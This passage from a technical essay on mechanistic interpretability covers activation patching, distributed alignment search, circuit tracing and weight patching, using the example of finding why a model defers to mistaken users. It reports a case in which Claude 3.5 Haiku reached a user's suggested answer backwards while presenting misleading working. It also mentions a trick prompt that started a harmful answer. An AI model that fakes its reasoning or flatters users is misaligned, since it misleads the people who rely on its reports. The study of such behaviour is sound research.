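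That result is encouraging for combining measurements, but the test was narrow. It fixed the Name Mover's output, so that head could not respond to the change in the S-Inhibition Head. In the published circuit, S-Inhibition Heads act through that response. The 2.62% therefore measures how the two outputs combine once both are set, and it doesn't conflict with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when later heads were free to respond. It also gives little evidence about routes that substitute for one another, since these two heads work in sequence.

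Kadu and colleagues end with a checklist for reporting patching results. Researchers should:

- state which kinds of mechanism they are considering, and how they summarise the internal states, before using the outputs to adjust either;
- record the internal states that their interventions reach, as well as the outputs;
- match the size of the interventions before comparing two methods;
- check any fitted model against joint interventions that it was not fitted to;
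- run the four-readout test before claiming that an effect carries over, with the tested states, margins and numerical noise reported;
- allow for the fact that runs sharing heads, prompts or templates are not independent.

In the paper's own experiments, joint patching appeared worse than single patching at detecting some interaction in 105 of the 185 runs when the ranges differed in size, but in 9 when the sizes matched.

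When a disposition has two suspected routes, the four-readout test needs only two extra readouts for each combination of states. It would show whether the copying head and the "am I right?" shortcut substitute for each other. But a researcher has to suspect both routes before testing them as a pair.

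## Can a patch work through a pathway the model does not use?

A patch is most likely to work through a route the model doesn't normally use when researchers patch only part of a component's state and let an optimiser choose the part. Researchers patch only part of the state because a head or MLP layer usually carries several features at once. In the Sydney case, replacing its whole output would transfer the user's opinion along with anything else that differs between the two prompts. If a single direction represents the opinion, it makes sense to replace only the output's value along that direction.

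### Patching along one direction

Let v be a direction of length 1. The amount of v in a state h is the dot product v · h, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. To patch along v, a researcher replaces the amount of v in one run (the target) with the amount in another (the source):

patched state = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Subspace patching is the same operation with one or more directions.

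The hard part is finding v. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "the answer depends on whether the user believes the claim". This determines what the network should answer after each patch if v really carries that belief. Starting from a random v, DAS patches many pairs of prompts and adjusts v to make those answers more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. The score is the share of new patches that produce the wanted answer. (Comparing a network with a simple causal model in this way is called causal abstraction.)

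Nothing in this procedure requires the network to use v on ordinary inputs. Training favours any direction that moves the output the right way.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can work through a pathway the model does not use. A patch along a direction v works only if the amount of v differs between the two runs and changing that amount can affect the output. These two properties can come from different parts of v. One part may be disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but nothing later in the network uses it. The other may be dormant, meaning that later components would respond to it but it hardly varies on normal inputs. Patching either part alone does nothing. When a researcher patches along v, the disconnected part determines how far the state moves, and some of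 that movement is along the dormant part, which can affect the output.

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. Neuron three does all the work, neuron one is disconnected and neuron two is dormant. Here is what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

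| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron three | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mix of neurons one and two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Neurons one and two, whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

For the equal mix, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source's component along v is 5/√2 and the target's is 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). Neuron two is now 2, although without the patch it is 0 for every input, and it contributes the 4 that the output needed.

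Patching the mix has the same effect on the output as patching neuron three. But replacing the full values of neurons one and two with those from the source run does not change the output, because neuron two is 0 in that run too. Patching the mix therefore works by activating a pathway that the model was not using.

### Name position and factual recall

MLP layers in real transformers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on the layer's output. Researchers can test whether a patch relies on these dimensions by splitting the learned direction into the part that the output weights discard and the part that they pass on, then patching along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the patch depended on the discarded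 part.

Makelov and colleagues tried this on the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Mover Heads whether the repeated name came first or second in the story. They used DAS to look for that signal in two places between these heads. One was the hidden state of the layer 8 MLP, which seemed to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream after layer 8, which has to carry the signal. They then patched between stories with the two names in opposite orders, hoping to make the model choose the wrong name:

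| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole hidden state | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

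A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. (Later components read every direction of the residual stream, so "disconnected" there means only that the three main Name Movers ignore it.)

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP state made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual direction kept nearly all its effect. It was also close to the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

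They tested both directions on names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen, so memorised details don't explain the MLP result. In a more telling check, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction in its hidden state that controlled the answer, with an even stronger effect. The effect of such a direction can't depend on a mechanism that training put in that layer.

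They expect the same effect in most MLP layers between two communicating components, because a layer's hidden state will reflect the message passing through the residual stream and its output weights can write in almost any direction. This argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the effect in only two settings.

The other setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" and trained a direction in an MLP layer to change the answer from Paris to Rome. The trained directions often succeeded, but they failed without their disconnected parts. Patching the whole MLP state had almost no effect on the choice between the two answers.

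This helps to explain a puzzle about editing facts. Peter Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that researchers could overwrite a fact by editing layers where, according to patching experiments, the model did not store it. The editing method, ROME, changes an MLP layer's output weights W by adding a very simple matrix built from two vectors:

new W = W + a bᵀ

For any hidden state x, the edit adds (b · x) a to the layer's output, so it measures how much of b the state contains and writes that much of a. A patch along v works very similarly, measuring a difference along v and writing a matching amount of Wv. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the new answer's probability hardly rose.

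An edit can therefore create a pathway to the new answer in a layer that never stored the old one, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. This is no objection to ROME, which is supposed to change the model. The same limit applies to dispositions. If a developer edits one layer and the model no longer agrees about Sydney, the developer has found a place where the agreement can be overridden, but its causal basis may still be intact elsewhere in the model.

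### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these effects are facts about how networks represent things, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

Their most technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects neuron three. The toy network's output weights are (0, 2, 1), so neuron three's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Neuron three therefore appears to depend on a disconnected part, even though it alone produces the network's output.

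This calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that this part spans, which amounts to stretching it back to length 1. The output is then 5, so neuron three now passes. The equal mix of neurons one and two also passes, because the network has only one output and the readable part of either direction, once stretched, is the same vector. Without the stretching, the mix gives 2.6 and looks better than neuron three. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without the stretching. A real MLP layer writes 768 numbers, which leaves more room for the two to differ.

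Wu and colleagues also show that the toy network looks different in other coordinates. If the equal mix becomes one of the axes, the network computes x − x + x, and the mix carries x just as neuron three does. Replacing neurons one and two in full counted against the mix only because we treated those two neurons as a unit. Replacing the entire hidden layer would have given 5, the same result as patching the mix.

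Makelov and colleagues had already accepted this about the toy network. They argue that attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs in a real transformer, so we have some reason to keep the boundaries between them. It would also be odd if nearly every MLP layer along the way contained two strong signals that cancelled almost exactly. I find the random weights more persuasive than either point, because they show that the effect doesn't need anything the layer has learned.

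The rest of the dispute is about the experiments. Wu and colleagues think a direction that flips 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answers, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, and that three contributions of this size together would flip the answer. Since dispositions come in degrees, a consistent shift in the odds matters somewhat even if the top answer stays the same.

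The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may encode nothing more general than "answer Rome". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as the name-position experiment did.

The two groups got nearly the same numbers on name position. In Wu and colleagues' runs, DAS flipped about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP. The groups disagree about what a successful patch should show. Wu and colleagues want to know what causal structure a network contains, and would count a well-supported dormant pathway as an interesting part of it. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does on normal inputs. A claim about the causal basis of a disposition needs the second kind of answer, because the basis has to produce the behaviour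 when the trigger occurs, and neuron two stays at 0 whatever the trigger.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the name-position results, even the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). This is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that most of the excess comes from the way DAS is trained, rather than from separating the relevant feature from clutter.

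Suppose the state changes by Δ between the two runs, and w is the output's gradient, as in attribution patching. For small changes, patching the whole state has the effect w · Δ, and patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect:

(w · d)(d · Δ)

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. These sum to 1 because, in this approximation, the effects of parts at right angles always add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way.

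The halfway direction gets its extra effect by moving the state along the second coordinate, although the input changes only the first. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion again.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, until the wanted answer is nearly certain, so training on it favours directions like these. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective, on 90 tasks and 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was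 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. With a loss that penalised the squared distance from the effect of replacing the input, the median difference from that effect was 3%.

Inside the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole input didn't help much here, because a single location usually produces only part of that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect of the whole state at the same location.

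The experiment shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the target the researcher set, which makes it a poor measure of what the model does. Training toward a target effect size can be expected to reach it, and a direction with the right size of effect may still be the wrong direction.

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the input's effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention patterns after the patch, three quarters of the total effect at these locations disappeared. A learned direction can make later heads attend to a position that they would otherwise mostly ignore.

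They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same location, either alone or as an addition to a patch at one other place in the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
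3. If the whole state has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the model uses the location.

They also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review containing the words "I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10, the DAS patch produces 86% of the input's effect, while patching the whole state produces about 10%. With attention frozen, the DAS patch produces only 9%.

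The check takes a few runs per pair of prompts and would catch the MLP direction in the name-position experiment, where the whole state had an effect of −8%. It has a blind spot for masked dispositions, though. Suppose that a retrained model still contains its tendency to agree with users, and that a suppressor in the same state cancels it. Patching the whole state transfers both and shows nothing, while a learned direction might pick out the tendency alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz answer the general worry about cancelling features by pointing out that the output receives only the net effect. That is true of the model's present behaviour, so failing the check is evidence that the model isn't using the direction now, but it leaves open whether the model would use it if the suppressor were gone. (Their models were also all base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.)

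### Harmless and harmful departures from normal states

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods, including DAS, move a model's states away from those it normally reaches. This is hard to avoid. For example, if a model's normal states fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point on the top edge gives a point outside the circle.

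A patch that moves the model's state away from its normal values often does no harm. Later layers may ignore the direction of the departure, or may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, and they show that this can happen without any training. In their example, a small network decides between classes A and B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive on every normal input. The patch adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state to states from B. The network then classifies both B inputs as A. For one input, the patch works through a unit that the network normally uses to recognise A. For the other, it works only through the third unit. An average success rate would not show this difference.

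A departure can also have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context. A hidden pathway does not weaken the claim that a direction can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works.

Their partial remedy adds a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of normal states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the departures from normal states without making the patches less accurate. They warn that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

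Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made that problem testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the experiment, so the models behaved as before. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success depended on them.

Distance from normal states was a bad guide to whether a patch had worked properly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to normal states than patches that succeeded properly, probably because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision. DAS also found the pathways readily. On the same task, when a pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from it.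 On subject–verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. These figures show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, but they don't measure how often real models contain one.

Liu and Chen had more success looking downstream of the patch. Their test keeps later neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of that range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

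In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of standard patches' successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, when DAS was barred from the most obvious directions. About 30% of DAS's successes then looked suspicious, but the cause couldn't be confirmed without a planted pathway.

The low figure need not conflict with the 4,300 locations that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because the two tests detect different things. Liu and Chen's test covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the prompt, and it caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted pathways whose neurons were all within its range. The effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found ran mostly through attention. A researcher who has trained a direction to control the Sydney answer would therefore need both tests, and a direction that passed both could still work through an unusual combination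 of ordinary-looking neurons.

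## What does circuit tracing add?

Activation patching tests a component or direction that a researcher already suspects. Circuit tracing starts from a word the model has produced and works backwards, so it can reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to test. Researchers trace the circuit in a partial copy of the model, which they build from more readable parts. Anything they find is a hypothesis about the original model until they test it there.

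### Splitting a state into features

Single neurons would be the obvious parts to trace, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an internal state x into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state from the list:

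f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, S(f) penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

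The features in a dictionary depend on its size, so it can't be treated as the model's own list of parts. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger one, 657 features (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. An earlier post on the same technique, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, put the share of new features at about a third.

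Larger dictionaries also merge concepts, because training penalises active features and one "blue square" feature incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary, it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as science, fame and Germany. So a dictionary may lack a feature for deferring to users just because it is too small, and any such feature a researcher does find may combine several tendencies.

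### From transcoders to an attribution graph

An SAE describes a state but not how an MLP layer computes it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so it is hard to trace how one feature leads to the next through the layer. They instead used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons.

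Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method on cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained these for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has four steps:

1. Replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The result is the replacement model. In the 18-layer case, the best one chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.)
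2. Correct the copy for one prompt. The researchers record the original's attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws on each position, and hold them fixed along with the normalisation. They also add an error term at each layer to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. Draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another.
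4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

After step 2 the copy reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. That is true by construction, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The point of the freezing is that effects between features become linear:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. In the Sydney case, suppose a "user believes this" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say yes" feature, so it contributes 3. A "capital is Canberra" feature with activation 4 and weight −0.5 contributes −2, and an error term contributes 0.5. The "say yes" feature then receives a total of 1.5, and the researcher can trace every contribution except the error term's 0.5 to a specific feature.

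To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strength of every path to the output. If one feature supplies 0.5 of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 0.6 of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.3. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group related features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

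They then test the graph by changing features in the original model, often by setting a group of features to the negative of their normal activations, and checking whether later features and the output change as expected. Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the copy and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with every further layer.

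### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can find no record of such a person. The graph for the start of the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features active on chat prompts of all kinds and from features for unfamiliar names. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and features for known people and known answers have negative edges to them. The model therefore seems to decline by default, and recognising the name seems to suppress this.

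Lindsey and colleagues tested this in both directions. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". Other results fitted less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and perturbations generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Large perturbations raise the risk of activating a dormant pathway.

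The circuit may explain some invented answers too. The model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write, but declined to name any paper by the less well-known Josh Batson. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by him too.

The experiments fit either a standing tendency to decline that recognition masks from inside the model, or a single disposition to decline when a name is unfamiliar, with the suppression as part of its causal basis. In either case, they give a reason to expect false answers about people whose names are familiar but about whose work the model has little information. The Batkin and Jordan answers alone would not give that reason. We are still inferring that the circuit found for a few names applies to people in general, and that later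 training added the default of declining to a model that would otherwise guess.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

The trace closest to the Sydney case involves arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, and said the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. In its written solution, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had apparently divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the user's answer.

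Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8, and inhibiting any group in the circuit weakened the groups after it. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the number that the user suggested, the model's working arrived at the new number. On a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

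That last test needs no access to the model's internals, and it already shows that the answer depends on the user's suggestion. The graph adds the route from the suggestion to the answer, which provides evidence that the written working misrepresents how the model got the number. But the graph does not show why the model used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues guess that features related to sycophancy may be involved, but the step where the model attends to the suggestion is part of the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed. This step matters most for a claim about a disposition. A model that defers to its user and a model that uses any available number when it can't calculate might have the same graph from that point on.

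The researchers also chose this prompt because they had a clear guess about what they would find. They raise the possibility of detecting such reasoning automatically, and others have since tried something similar. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of attribution graphs to tell sound reasoning steps from faulty ones, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected words of a model's reasoning. Such a detector could work even if no one knew why a model relies on its user's answer.

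### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. That fraction is their own judgement rather than a score, but it implies that most traces fail, so a failed trace is weak evidence that no mechanism exists.

Error terms are one reason a trace can fail. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. An error term has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Transcoders probably do worst on unusual prompts like this one, and such prompts may be needed to bring out a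 rarely triggered disposition.

Freezing attention is a more serious limitation. When the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph mostly shows that it copied the letter from the option it had marked as correct, but not how it recognised that option. In another case, a trick prompt got the model to begin a harmful answer before it broke off with a sentence starting "However". Setting the "new sentence" features to zero made the model refuse outright when attention was frozen, but carry on with the harmful answer when attention was free to respond.

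Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, one at each of the two positions that attention connects, although there would be very many pairs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites later work that traces attention through interactions between features.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed "can't answer" features only because they had a second prompt that activated those features. If later training taught a model to suppress its tendency to agree, a graph of its polite correction about Sydney may not show that tendency at all.

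### Matching outputs by a different computation

Suppose that in all the text used to train a transcoder, users who state an opinion also add "am I right?". The original layer responds to the opinion, but the transcoder learns to respond to the phrase. Its reconstruction is perfect on that text but wrong when a user states an opinion without the phrase. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even zero error on the training text would not show that a transcoder uses the original's mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point on philosophical grounds. It argues that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it can establish only what behavioural evidence can.

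Perturbing the original model gives some evidence about whether the replacement model works the same way, because the effects occur in the original. But it tests only the links that researchers choose to perturb, and Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups of features at whichever layer gave the largest effect. High agreement between the two models' outputs is no substitute for these tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a network of 0.6 billion parameters matched 98.7% of its tokens on the task, and takes this to rule out poor decomposition as the reason it found no circuit for extracting information at that size. The match makes poor decomposition less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a replacement model could produce the same tokens by a different method.

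*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides direct evidence that much of a transcoder's structure has no counterpart in the layer it imitates. The researchers examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that some features were near copies of single neurons. These features accounted for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. When the researchers compared how each transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input, the agreement came mainly from the near copies. The other features also varied more between training runs. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were near copies of neurons.

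Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from only the most active neurons plus a learned linear correction. It predicted the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly inferior to transcoders, but they did not use such a correction. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without mattering to behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, which is to penalise a transcoder during training when its derivatives differ from the original's.

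Anthropic has released open-source tools for circuit tracing, and other researchers have extended the method to models that read images (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and models that generate them (*DifFRACT*, 2026). Researchers can better test whether the graphs it produces are right by tracing a mechanism they already understand. The interpretability company Goodfire chose the mechanism GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of years before it.

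Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a partial success. The graph quickly led to relevant features, without the laborious experiments behind the original finding, but those features gave a messier picture of the mechanism. One of the most influential features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another favoured smaller numbers, and a third contributed only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. Goodfire could not explain why several features affected the output differently from what their most activating texts suggested. The mismatch does not prove that the transcoder computes the answer differently, because Goodfire measured each feature in isolation and selected them all from a single prompt. A researcher who didn't already know the mechanism might still have concluded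 that GPT-2 memorises separate years.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, but a disposition covers every prompt that contains its trigger. The features in one prompt's graph may not appear in another's. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. Similarly, a tendency to agree with mistaken users could appear as one set of features on geography prompts and another on poetry prompts, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

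One way to cover more prompts is to combine graphs. Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. Another is to study the replacement model's weights, which are the same on every prompt. The direct connection from feature s to a later feature t is:

V = (sum of what s writes before t's layer) · (direction that t reads)

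Many of these connections are meaningless because they join features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply V by E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t], where a is a feature's activation and E is an average over many texts. In the refusal case, this reweighting revealed that features for particular kinds of harm feed into general "harmful request" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the model learned about the separate harms from ordinary text, and that later training connected them to refusal.

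The correction works badly for suppression. If a "known answer" feature always drives the "can't answer" feature to zero, then a_s a_t is zero whenever the suppression works, and the weighted connection vanishes however strong V is. Such a search could therefore miss the central link in the Batkin and Jordan trace, and any other internal mask. The weights also come from the copy rather than the original model.

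### Patching weights instead of activations

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work on the original weights, where the causal basis of a disposition has to be. Their starting point is that a component can matter a great deal in activation patching because it collects or amplifies a signal, even if training put the ability somewhere else. They give a base model and a further-trained version of it the same input, and copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model.

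They study instruction following. They first find a direction v by averaging the difference between the trained model's states with and without an instruction, and pick the layer where steering along v best restores the behaviour. They then measure how closely each model's state at that layer aligns with v. A component's score is the share of the gap between the two models that closes when its weights are transplanted, which is the same recovery measure as in activation patching.

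Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient approximation like the one in attribution patching. They conclude that the ability likely originates in early-layer components, that attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the signal, and that later components turn it into a response. The scores also helped them merge several specialised models into one, which gives the scores some independent support.

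Weight patching can detect only what differs between the two models. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about refusals, the method would find the connections that later training added but not the older knowledge of harms that they use. Transplanting one component at a time also misses components that only work together. A transplant that recovers v may still not recover the behaviour, because the model may also produce the behaviour through routes that do not pass through v. To study the Sydney case, a researcher would need a deferential model and its base model, and would have to check whether the transplanted weights make the base model agree with mistaken users as well as shift its internal state.

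## Is there only one mechanism to find?

More than one circuit might pass the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. Suppose an experiment measures only the sum of a and b, and the sum is 5. Then a = 1 and b = 4 fit as well as a = 2 and b = 3, and repeating the measurement won't show which pair is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks have the same problem. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's criteria. Two explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, are rivals if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

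### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Then they looked for explanations in the two ways researchers use on larger models.

One way to look for a mechanism is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Researchers took a network that computes XOR, ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate (AND, OR and so on) consistent with each neuron's activations. The average circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

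The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by searching for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings in total, not counting those already covered by a broader mapping.

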